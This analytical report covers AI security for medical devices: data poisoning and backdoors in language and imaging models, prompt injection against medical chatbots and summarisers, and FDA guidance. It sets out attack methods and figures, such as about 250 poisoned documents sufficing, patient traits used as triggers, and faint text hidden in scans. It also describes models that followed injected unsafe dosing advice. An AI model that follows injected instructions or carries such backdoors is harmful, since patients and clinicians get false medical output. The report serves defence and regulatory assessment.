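Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment on data poisoning in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They added false medical articles written by AI, including a fabricated study on the safety of brain surgery without anaesthesia. Misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical output, and the most popular open-source tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The attack used no trigger, so any user who asked about the subject might get the false answer.

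The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a map of established medical relationships. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of malicious content. Before relying on it, a manufacturer would also need to know how often it flags correct answers.

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.001%, the number of poisoned documents needed would grow with the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest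 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. A manufacturer therefore can't argue that a large dataset protects against poisoning.

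A clinician would notice gibberish at once, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether subtler behaviour needs more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another of their backdoors. They also did not test whether backdoors survive a realistic version of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as showing that backdoors do.

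Newer studies show more variation in how poisoning affects models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested slanted comments in public web discussions. When these made up 0.1% of the training text, the smallest model preferred the attacker's favoured answer 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Later training as an assistant left about 40% of the effect in that model but under 15% in models more than ten times larger. All of these models are small by commercial standards.

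Poisoning attacks assume that the attacker can add to the training data. This is realistic for devices built on models trained on web data, because anyone can publish a web page. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60. But if a manufacturer trains a tumour-marking program from scratch on scans from partner hospitals, poisoning it takes someone inside the data supply.

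### Insiders at hospitals and labelling firms

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical scenarios, but runs no attacks of its own. It concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a training set of a million, and a program that detects pneumonia starts to miss it in one group of patients.

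The assumed attacker is a radiology technician, a research coordinator or someone else who handles data as part of the job, with no access to the manufacturer's code or the finished device. This fits how manufacturers obtain scans much better than an attack through the web does. Many backdoors are impractical because someone has to alter a scan in the hospital to trigger them. If the model learns to fail for patients of a certain age or sex, no alteration is needed because that characteristic is the trigger.

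The paper's figures for how many poisoned samples an attack needs are less convincing than its account of who has access to the training data. By the paper's own description, the imaging results come largely from benchmarks of everyday pictures, with some medical datasets among them. The finding about large training sets comes from language models, where Souly and colleagues used a conspicuous trigger phrase. Teaching a model to overlook pneumonia in all women is probably harder, because correctly labelled images of women in the training set counteract the false labels. Kulkarni and colleagues' clearest examples needed false labels on three-quarters of a group's positive images, which in a large group means far more than 250. A labelling contractor could change that many labels, but a technician at one of 50 hospitals probably couldn't.

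Researchers' assumptions about attackers deserve scrutiny in general. In *SoK*, Chang (2024) calls security research on healthcare AI "highly unbalanced" in the attackers and clinical settings it covers. Chang also asked 106 healthcare practitioners how realistic the usual assumptions are.

None of these studies reports the poisoning of a marketed medical device. Abtahi and colleagues say that their scenarios are not documented incidents, and that their estimate of six to 12 months or more before anyone notices an attack rests on expert judgement. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since a good backdoor leaves ordinary results normal and poisoning aimed at one group looks like familiar bias. Nor does it excuse manufacturers from assessing the threat, because FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists data poisoning among AI threats.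 Without a record of attacks, however, the case for an AI-specific control has to rest on who could reach the data and what harm would follow.

### Models from a supplier

Many manufacturers start from a pre-trained model that another organisation built. This saves data and computing time, but they also inherit the model's flaws. An attacker may have poisoned the supplier's training data or altered the model after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of the second kind, in which the researchers inserted false medical facts by changing a finished model's stored numbers, without changing any training data.

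Khan and colleagues studied an attack on a smaller component, the "prompt". The medical models in their study match images with text descriptions. A developer can adapt such a model, without changing the model itself, by training a prompt, which is a short set of numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis. The attacker trains the prompt and a faint noise trigger together. An earlier version of the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on several medical models without affecting accuracy on clean images.

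The attacker in this study could be a company that adapts models for customers, or someone who posts a prompt in a public repository. Both scenarios fit how small manufacturers work. In the first, the customer may supply clean data and still get back a compromised component. But the attacker would also need a way to add the noise to a patient's scan.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a backdoored prompt works on a model other than the one it was made for. Across four models and six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, the backdoor sometimes carried over, but unevenly, so switching to another base model is not a dependable repair. Training a replacement prompt on a small clean dataset, while also training it to differ from the suspect one, reduced the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images. A manufacturer with enough clean data could just discard the downloaded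 prompt and train its own.

### What raises or lowers plausibility

| Feature of the device | Poisoning is harder | Poisoning is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Scans from named hospitals under contract | Text or images from the open web |
| Labels | Two people label each scan independently | One contractor labels a whole group of patients |
| Training | The manufacturer holds and can inspect all the data | Hospitals train locally and send only changes to the model |
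| Starting model | The manufacturer trains from scratch, or knows the supplier's data | An anonymous upload, or a supplier that keeps its data secret |
| Updates | A locked model, which stays the same after release | Regular retraining on data that customers return |

Adding contributors increases some poisoning risks and reduces others. If 50 hospitals supply scans, more people have an opportunity to add false ones, and a small batch is easier to overlook. A manufacturer with only three hospitals can check each one closely, but a single dishonest hospital then supplies a third of the data. The number of contributors for each patient group matters most. If one children's hospital provides every scan of a child, it can mislabel all of them, and the manufacturer will have no other hospital's data to check them against.

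In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data, and a central server combines the changes. Patients' scans never leave the hospital, which protects privacy but also prevents the manufacturer from inspecting them. The server can discount changes that differ sharply from the rest, but Abtahi and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can keep malicious changes within the normal range. They also warn that the manufacturer may never find out which hospital sent them. A manufacturer that uses federated learning therefore gives up the most direct check on its data, which is a good reason to require an AI-specific control in its place.

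### Retraining under a change control plan

A manufacturer that wants to improve its model after release can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must implement them exactly as planned.

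FDA reviews the retraining method before the manufacturer collects the new data. Suppose the authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the tumour-marking program every six months on scans that customers return. The reviewers cannot know which hospitals will be returning scans in two years, who will correct the labels, or whether someone will have broken into an archive. A judgement that poisoning was implausible for the first version, which learned from three research hospitals' scans, does not carry over to a version that learned from the scans of 200 customers. The threat review at each retraining therefore has to cover poisoning again.

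Checking only the new data isn't enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to make a language model answer in German by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers containing a trigger. A model fine-tuned on those lists alone never did so. The backdoor appeared once the researchers mixed in clean lists without the trigger, and adding more clean lists strengthened it. The clean lists probably had this effect because they let the model compare examples with and without the trigger. When every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger in particular.

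The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, as new scans of the same organ would. The study included no medical images, so the danger to a tumour-marking program is a hypothesis. It is still a reason to repeat backdoor checks on the whole training set and the finished model, because a poisoned batch that looked harmless in 2026 could become active when the manufacturer adds clean data in 2028.

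The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a sensible place for these checks. It can name the permitted data sources, cap the share of each patient group's data that comes from one contributor, and limit how far any group's miss rate may rise from one version to the next. It is better to write these rules at the start, because changing an authorised plan may require a new submission, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024).

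### Telling poisoning from drift

If a program starts to miss more tumours, the usual explanation is drift caused by changes in patients or equipment. Poisoning can lead customers to make the same complaint.

For a locked model, the manufacturer can first check that the installed file is identical to the one it released. If it is, recent poisoning cannot explain a gradual decline in performance, because the model has not changed since release. Changes in patients or equipment are much more likely causes, although someone may have started using a backdoor that was already in the model at release. Failures that share an odd feature, such as the same mark on every missed scan, would suggest a backdoor.

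For a retrained model, the manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans. Suppose both versions find 92 of 100 tumours in adults, but in children the old version finds 92 of 100 and the new one finds only 78. Because the scans are the same, a change in patients cannot directly explain the drop, so something in the retraining caused it. The manufacturer can retrain without each contributor's new data in turn to see when the drop disappears. The stored scans should include recent ones, because a model that has properly adapted to new scanners may do slightly worse on images from old ones.

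This identifies the source of the bad data but not whether anyone corrupted it on purpose. A hospital that exported its labels in the wrong column by mistake would leave the same trace as a saboteur. The effect on patients is the same either way, so the manufacturer should return to the previous version while it investigates.

Abtahi and colleagues also suggest comparing several different models. If models from different suppliers agree but differ from their older versions, medicine has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from the others, particularly for one group of patients, that model needs investigation. They admit that nobody has validated the method in clinical use, and a manufacturer would need several extra models. The method would also fail if all the suppliers had started from the same compromised base.

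### What each check can catch

Provenance records show where each scan came from, who labelled it, when it arrived and which model versions were trained on it. The manufacturer needs these records to limit any contributor's share of the data or to remove one hospital's data after a problem. They don't detect poisoning, because a dishonest contributor's scans have accurate records too. They take few resources compared with adversarial training and don't reduce accuracy, so they are easy to justify even when an attack seems unlikely.

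A hash is a short code calculated from a file, such as a dataset or model. Comparing hashes can reveal whether someone edited the training set after the quality checks or swapped a model file during download. It can also reveal whether a web image has changed since the dataset's compilers listed it. It can't detect data that was already false when the hash was calculated. If a supplier trained its model on poisoned data, the downloaded file will still match the supplier's published hash. An intruder who controls the supplier's website can replace both the file and its hash, so the supplier should also sign them.

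Anomaly detectors look for training examples that a model processes differently from others with the same label. Tamang tested two, spectral analysis and clustering. Spectral analysis looks for examples that stand out along one direction in the model's internal activity. Clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by that activity and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. On the chest X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and raised no false alarms on clean data.

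When 10% of a training set of everyday pictures was poisoned, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Spectral analysis did little better than guessing. Clustering probably failed because, by default, it flags a group only if the group makes up at most 35% of its class. Each of the ten classes began as a tenth of the dataset, so the poison doubled the size of the class the attacker chose and made up half of it. With 5% poisoned, the share was a third and clustering found 96% of the poisoned images, so a manufacturer using the default settings would have been better protected against the smaller attack.

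Better settings won't fix every weakness in Tamang's detectors. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified model of neural networks, that some backdoors work without leaving a spectral trace. The detectors also need the whole training set, which a manufacturer that bought its base model usually doesn't have.

Held-out tests work best if the test scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data and are labeled by independent readers. Otherwise the same false labels may appear in both the training and test data, and the model's errors will be scored as correct. The test set also has to include every patient group that matters. When Kulkarni and colleagues poisoned the labels of patients under 20, tests on two large outside datasets did not reveal the damage because those datasets contained no children.

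Even an excellent test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. The manufacturer can add likely triggers, such as corner marks, text labels and faint noise, to test scans and check whether the output changes. Passing that test rules out only the triggers the manufacturer tried. If the base model's origin is unknown, choosing another supplier may cost the manufacturer less than continuing to test for possible triggers.

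## Prompt injection and misuse of generative devices

Prompt injection requires only a way to get text to the finished model, whereas planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model before release. Many generative devices process text from a large number of people. Suppose a hospital uses a program built on a large language model to summarise referral letters from family doctors. Anyone who can write such a letter, or edit one on its way, can add a line telling the model to leave out an allergy. If the model follows that instruction, the hospital doctor reads a fluent summary that omits the allergy.

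### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from content

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The manufacturer's instructions usually come first, followed by the letter, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what text should come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the manufacturer's text priority. The trained model usually does so, but this is not guaranteed. Every word of the letter can still affect every word of the summary, and the model could not summarise the letter without this influence.

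Database programmers once had a similar problem, when people typed commands into a form's name field and the database ran them. They solved it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. An ordinary language model has no equivalent safeguard because it processes instructions and content in the same way.

Medical text makes the problem worse because legitimate records are full of instructions. A discharge letter includes instructions to stop one drug and start another, and a corrected radiology report may include an instruction to disregard the previous version. Filtering out every sentence phrased as an order would remove some of the most important information in the record. The device has to infer from context whom an instruction is meant for, and it will sometimes be wrong.

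The usual input protections are weaker for referral letters than for scans. A signature shows that a scan has not changed since it left the scanner, which is normally enough to trust it. A signature on a referral letter shows who sent it, but the sender may be the attacker or may have pasted in someone else's text. The hospital cannot refuse outside letters, because reading them is the device's purpose. A manufacturer will therefore struggle to defend a low exploitability rating by saying that attackers cannot reach the input.

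Motives for prompt injection are easier to imagine than motives for manipulating a scan. A patient may want an opioid prescription or an earlier appointment. A supplement company may hide a recommendation in a web page, hoping medical chatbots will retrieve it.

### Experiments on medical images and medical advice

Clusmann and colleagues (2025) published the best-known test on images, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, in *Nature Communications*. They tested whether instructions placed in the input could make four general-purpose models, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, fail to report lesions. Some instructions were written in the medical image itself, in text too small or too faint for a person to notice easily. Across 594 attacks, all four models were susceptible.

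The attackers in this experiment did not need access to the models' internals, a substitute model, or a calculation of which pixels to change, because the hidden text was ordinary language. The attack therefore takes much less effort than the manipulated inputs described earlier and is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Signing scans at the scanner would still expose text that someone added afterwards, but it would not protect a device that accepts photographs from patients.

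In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran 216 scripted conversations between a patient and a model, half with an injection and half without. The 12 scenarios ranged from recommending unproven supplements to recommending drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy.

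| Measure | Conversations in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| All three models, at the turn where the model gave its main advice | 102 of 108 (94.4%) |
| All three models, still in effect at the follow-up | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 each |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Scenarios with the gravest harm, such as thalidomide in pregnancy | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |

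A smaller trial used one pregnancy scenario on three larger models. The attack worked in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate a success rate, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But the results do show that using a larger model was not enough to stop the attack.

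For a manufacturer's risk file, how malicious text reaches the model matters more than how often the attack succeeds. Lee and colleagues' program inserted the text into the patient's own messages, as a compromised browser extension might. An attacker with that much control over the browser could also change the displayed answer without touching the model. Conventional controls that secure the app and its connection would deal with both attacks. An instruction inside a letter or a retrieved web page is harder to deal with because it arrives through a channel that is working as designed.

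Neither study tested a finished medical device, with its own instructions, filters and clinician. All seven of the smaller or older models have newer successors, which may resist these particular attacks better. A manufacturer has to repeat such tests on the exact device it sells, and should let the testers adapt their wording to the device's defences, as real attackers would.

### Limiting what an injection can achieve

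Filters for suspicious text are worth having, but a manufacturer cannot assume that they will catch everything. A sounder plan is to limit the damage that a successful injection can do. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, gives an example in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It describes UpDoc, a product for following up with patients between visits, as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside".

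A language model might ask a patient with diabetes for the morning's glucose reading and pass the number to a fixed, clinician-approved rule that calculates the dose. A prompt injection could make the model pass on a wrong number, but it could not rewrite the rule or exceed its maximum dose. A false number within the normal range would still get through, so the maker would have to show the reading to the patient for confirmation or take it directly from the meter.

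The letter summariser can't rely on such a rule, because its output is free text. Its maker could take allergies and current drugs from the structured fields of the patient's record, show them separately and leave only the narrative to the model. That doesn't protect facts that appear only in the letter. The doctor can find them by opening the letter, but the hospital bought the program so that doctors would not have to read every letter in full.

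### Misuse without an attacker

Generative devices can also harm people through unintentional misuse. A hospital may use a summariser on children's letters because the software accepts them, even though it was approved for adult cardiology letters. A program trained to classify scans usually has a fixed list of outputs, whereas a generative model will produce a plausible answer to nearly any question, and its user gets no error message when a request falls outside what the manufacturer tested.

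Overreliance is harder to see because the user is doing the permitted task. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, gives the example of a tool that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician and inserts a diagnosis that neither mentioned. The clinician might notice the error just after the consultation, but a colleague who opens the record a month later has no way to know. If the first 200 summaries were accurate, the clinician will probably read the next one faster and be less likely to catch an error. In ISO 14971 terms, P2 rises while the model's error rate stays the same. A manufacturer that measured P2 in a short trial with attentive volunteers will have underestimated it.

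Patients may also use a tool meant for clinicians. A doctor who asks for the usual range of a drug's dose knows to check kidney function first, but a patient given the same answer may take the drug without checking. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that FDA is considering whether patients face greater risk because they are less able to judge an answer's reliability. FDA has also asked about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. For a professional tool, the conventional control of checking users' credentials at login removes most of the risk, but it fails if a hospital copies the tool's answers into a portal that patients can read.

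### Where foreseeable misuse ends

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to document reasonably foreseeable misuse along with the intended use. Such misuse, whether by lay or professional users, includes mistakes and predictable deliberate acts, such as muffling a pump's alarm.

The opposite term, abnormal use, comes from IEC 62366-1, the international standard on designing medical devices for safe use. Use is abnormal only if the user deliberately acts against normal use and the maker has no further reasonable way to control the act through the user interface. An honest mistake therefore never counts, and neither does a deliberate violation that the maker could reasonably have prevented or made safer through the interface's design.

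The second condition makes the boundary depend on what engineering can currently do. If no practical method could keep a chatbot on its subject, a manufacturer might fairly argue that determined users are beyond its control. That argument weakens once filters and limits that do this are commonly available, even though the users' behaviour has not changed.

A chatbot for people with diabetes is a good test case. Its maker intends it to explain the disease and the types of insulin, and its instructions rule out advice on dosing. A user asks what long-acting insulin does, mentions a high blood sugar reading that morning, and then asks whether other people would take more insulin, and within a few turns the chatbot suggests two extra units.

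| What happens | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| The user asks about their own readings and gets a dose | Reasonably foreseeable misuse, together with a failure of the device to stay within its purpose |
| The user claims to be a nurse in order to get a dose | Still reasonably foreseeable, because people who cannot reach a doctor will predictably try it |
| The user pastes in wording from the internet that is known to defeat the chatbot's limits | Reasonably foreseeable once such wording circulates widely, and arguable before that |
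| The user breaks into the software, removes the limits and runs the model alone | Abnormal use |
| A web page that the chatbot retrieves contains a hidden instruction to recommend a dose | An attack by someone else, which belongs in the security risk assessment and then in the safety file |

The first row is the most common case. It is very predictable that people will ask a diabetes chatbot about their own diabetes, though this is also where a manufacturer would be most tempted to blame the user. The user may not notice the change from information to advice, since no single question looks like a request for a prescription. The manufacturer has to treat a wrong dose as a hazardous situation, estimate the harm and add controls that do more than warn the user.

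Testing single questions will underestimate this risk. If each reply had a hypothetical 1% chance of giving dosing advice, and replies were independent, a conversation of 20 replies would include such advice about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Real replies are not independent, and the risk may grow as the conversation becomes more personal. The manufacturer needs to test whole conversations, including long ones in which the user is worried, persistent and polite.

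### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for applications. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington, another law firm, expects in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

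The paper proposes placing each function on a grid. One axis is what the function does, with four levels: it gives information that does not direct anyone, gives information that directs an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts on its own. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics reports several of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, as does telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin, although both functions only provide information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

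The diabetes chatbot would start in a low position and move to a high one during the conversation. FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Innolitics adds that FDA would judge a chat by the course it could realistically take. Under that approach, the chatbot's maker could not claim the low position based on the opening questions.

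Lenz, an adviser on device regulation, compares the grid with ISO 14971 in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The consequence axis corresponds to severity, and the activity axis to probability, because less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The comparison is useful, but the activity axis covers only P2, the chance that a wrong output leads to harm. It leaves out P1, the chance that a wrong output occurs, and, for attacks, exploitability. Two summarisers could occupy the same square even though one reads only notes typed by hospital staff and the other reads emails from the public, which make it far more exposed to prompt injection. A manufacturer that used the grid alone would give both the same controls.

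The proposed tests fill part of that gap. FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device first goes through standard tests, called benchmarks, and then through some form of confirmation in real or realistic clinical conditions. The tests would apply to the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, because the underlying model alone lacks the product's instructions and limits. The paper lists ten elements to test. Three bear directly on injection and misuse:

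| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| S.2, staying within scope | Whether the device keeps to its purpose under adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that wander |
| S.3, uncertainty and deferral | Whether it sounds confident about contested or outdated information |
| A.1, agentic skills | Whether it plans within safe limits, recognises errors from its tools and stops for human approval before steps that nobody can undo |

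S.2 uses the same test for attackers and for patients who stray from the device's intended use. This is sensible because in both cases the device ends up doing something its maker never validated. S.2 also counts excessive refusal as a failure. A chatbot that declines every question mentioning insulin would avoid giving bad dosing advice, but it would also turn away someone describing symptoms of dangerously low blood sugar.

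Passing such a benchmark would give limited assurance against attackers. If a device stays within scope in all 300 attempts, then by a standard statistical rule its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That figure cannot serve as P1 for a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for attempts the test left out. It is better evidence for ordinary misuse, provided the test conversations resemble what patients write. If the benchmark is public, its questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any safer.

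A.1 concerns agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps and can use other software. Prompt injection is more dangerous in these systems because it can cause an action. For example, if a system reads patients' messages and can renew prescriptions, a message with a hidden instruction could cause a renewal that no clinician wanted. If the part that reads messages can only propose a renewal and a pharmacist has to approve it, the same injection produces a strange request for the pharmacist to review. FDA proposes no separate rules for agentic systems and asks whether they need extra evaluation. Arnold & Porter cite the reduced opportunity for human review as one reason.

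### When the vendor changes the model

Many manufacturers will build on a base model that another company owns and hosts. That company can change the model without the manufacturer doing anything. A new version may be better at medicine in general but respond differently to the manufacturer's instructions, so the device's controls against prompt injection may fail some tests that they passed before the update.

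In Question 24, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract can require the vendor to give notice and keep the old version available for a fixed time. Fixing the device to one version (pinning) prevents unexpected changes until the vendor retires that version. The manufacturer then has to move to a new version on the vendor's timetable, so it needs enough notice to repeat its tests.

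Regular testing can catch changes that the vendor did not announce. In 2024, Innolitics proposed running the same tests every night and comparing the results. This works only with enough tests. If the device leaves its scope in 1% of test conversations and a silent update raises that to 3%, the expected number of failures in 100 conversations a night rises from one to three. But even without an update, three or more failures would occur on about one night in 12. With 2,000 conversations, the expected number rises from 20 to 60, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

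FDA is considering options for handling changes to a device after approval, ranging from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to advance permission from FDA. A predetermined change control plan could cover some of these changes. Hall Render sees a tension, because such a plan describes changes in advance and a manufacturer can hardly describe what a vendor will do next year. The plan could instead specify the tests that any new version must pass, including the prompt injection tests, and require the manufacturer to keep using the old version until the new one passes.

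The paper also raises the idea of a confidential file that a model's developer could submit to FDA and device manufacturers could cite. It might describe the training data, known failures, safety limits and commitments to announce updates. Submitting the file would not mean that FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would remain responsible for its product. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA asks what would persuade developers to file when they have little incentive to disclose this information.

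### What industry, clinicians and patients want

More than 500 comments arrived, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and hospitals, supports the two axes but says they give no consistent basis for placing a device. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and it warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around a category instead of the risk. The complaint about consistency is fair, because two honest teams could place the diabetes chatbot in different squares, just as two analysts can give the same flaw different CVSS scores.

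The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is sound for a tool with fixed outputs. But a generative tool can go from gathering information to recommending a change of medication within a conversation, so its maker would first have to show that it does not. The Chamber proposes looking at the actual path from output to clinical action, which would support asking for that evidence.

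Other industry groups had stated their positions before the paper appeared. According to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*, AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that FDA's existing framework was probably adequate for generative AI. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed opposed duplicative or prescriptive monitoring rules in its comments on an earlier FDA request. CTA, a consumer technology trade association, wanted guidance specific to generative AI without burdensome mandates, but conceded that few established protocols specify who should monitor these tools once hospitals have them.

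The paper's most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this exchange because studies before sale are expensive and test only one version of the model. Lenz doubts that it will happen, since FDA has offered similar bargains before and has been reluctant to make them. The exchange works well for gradual decline in a device's performance, which monitoring can catch while the damage is small. It is less suited to prompt injection, because an attack can be fully effective on its first day and a skilled attacker will try to keep the results looking ordinary. New forms of attack will also appear after approval, so a manufacturer needs both monitoring and testing before sale.

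Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Makers should be responsible for the model's resistance to injection, which a hospital cannot easily test. But the hospital decides whether the device reads emails from the public and whether patients see its output, and the maker cannot control either decision. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly, and that vendors should supply products that keep working, which in Owens's experience does not always happen.

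Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers advertise them for health. FDA does not currently oversee general commercial chatbots, and a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised any generative device. Innolitics counts UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a device containing a language model. The spokesperson and Innolitics may disagree about whether a conversational layer around a fixed protocol makes the whole device generative.

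The gap in oversight also affects a regulated device's risk assessment. If the diabetes chatbot refuses to answer a patient, the patient can ask a general chatbot the same question, with no clinician involved and no dose limit. The manufacturer can reasonably foresee this, so a refusal should direct the patient to a nurse or an emergency line instead of ending the conversation.

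## What the US regulator expects and when

FDA's discussion paper on generative devices sets no expectations, so a manufacturer that applies to sell an AI-enabled device in the United States in late 2026 has to work from three other texts. They differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | Devices covered | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Law, in effect since 29 March 2023 | "Cyber devices", which can connect to the internet | Not mentioned in the definition or the duties |
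| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, but not binding | Devices with cybersecurity considerations, connected or not | Named among the devices to which FDA's general security objectives may apply |
| Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft, marked "Not for Implementation" on every page | Devices that use an AI model for a medical function | Throughout, with attacks in section XII |

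FDA's list of seven AI risks, which starts with data poisoning, comes from the 2025 draft, though people often mistakenly attribute it to the final 2026 guidance. A manufacturer that confuses the two will treat a draft's suggestions as settled policy. It may also overlook how much the final guidance already covers without naming any attack on AI.

### Section 524B

FDA's cybersecurity guidance sets out the law's definition of a cyber device, which is one that includes software the applicant validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to meet this definition. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices.

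FDA considers the internet condition met if a device can connect by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to. Its examples include Bluetooth, serial ports and USB ports, even if a technician uses the port only briefly for servicing. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a tumour-marking workstation from the law by telling hospitals to keep it offline.

The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties when it applies to FDA:

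- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them in coordination with the people who report them.
- It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure. It must also supply patches, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
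- It must provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

These duties suit ordinary software better than a trained model. A bill of materials will show that the device uses a machine-learning library with a known flaw, but not who labelled the training scans. The duty to patch is also hard to apply to manipulated inputs, because no patch fully protects a model against them.

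Training data is most likely to come under the law through the phrase "related systems." FDA mentions update servers, other devices and connections to hospital networks. It doesn't mention training servers, but these are only examples. If hospitals return scans and a server uses them to produce the next version of the model, that server is very likely a related system. A manufacturer that trained its model once, years before sale, on computers that never connect to the device has a better case for leaving those computers out.

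### The final guidance covers more than connected devices

The 2026 guidance explains how to comply with section 524B, but it also applies to devices that cannot connect to anything and devices that manufacturers can sell without applying to FDA. When FDA writes "should" in guidance, it is making a recommendation, so a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

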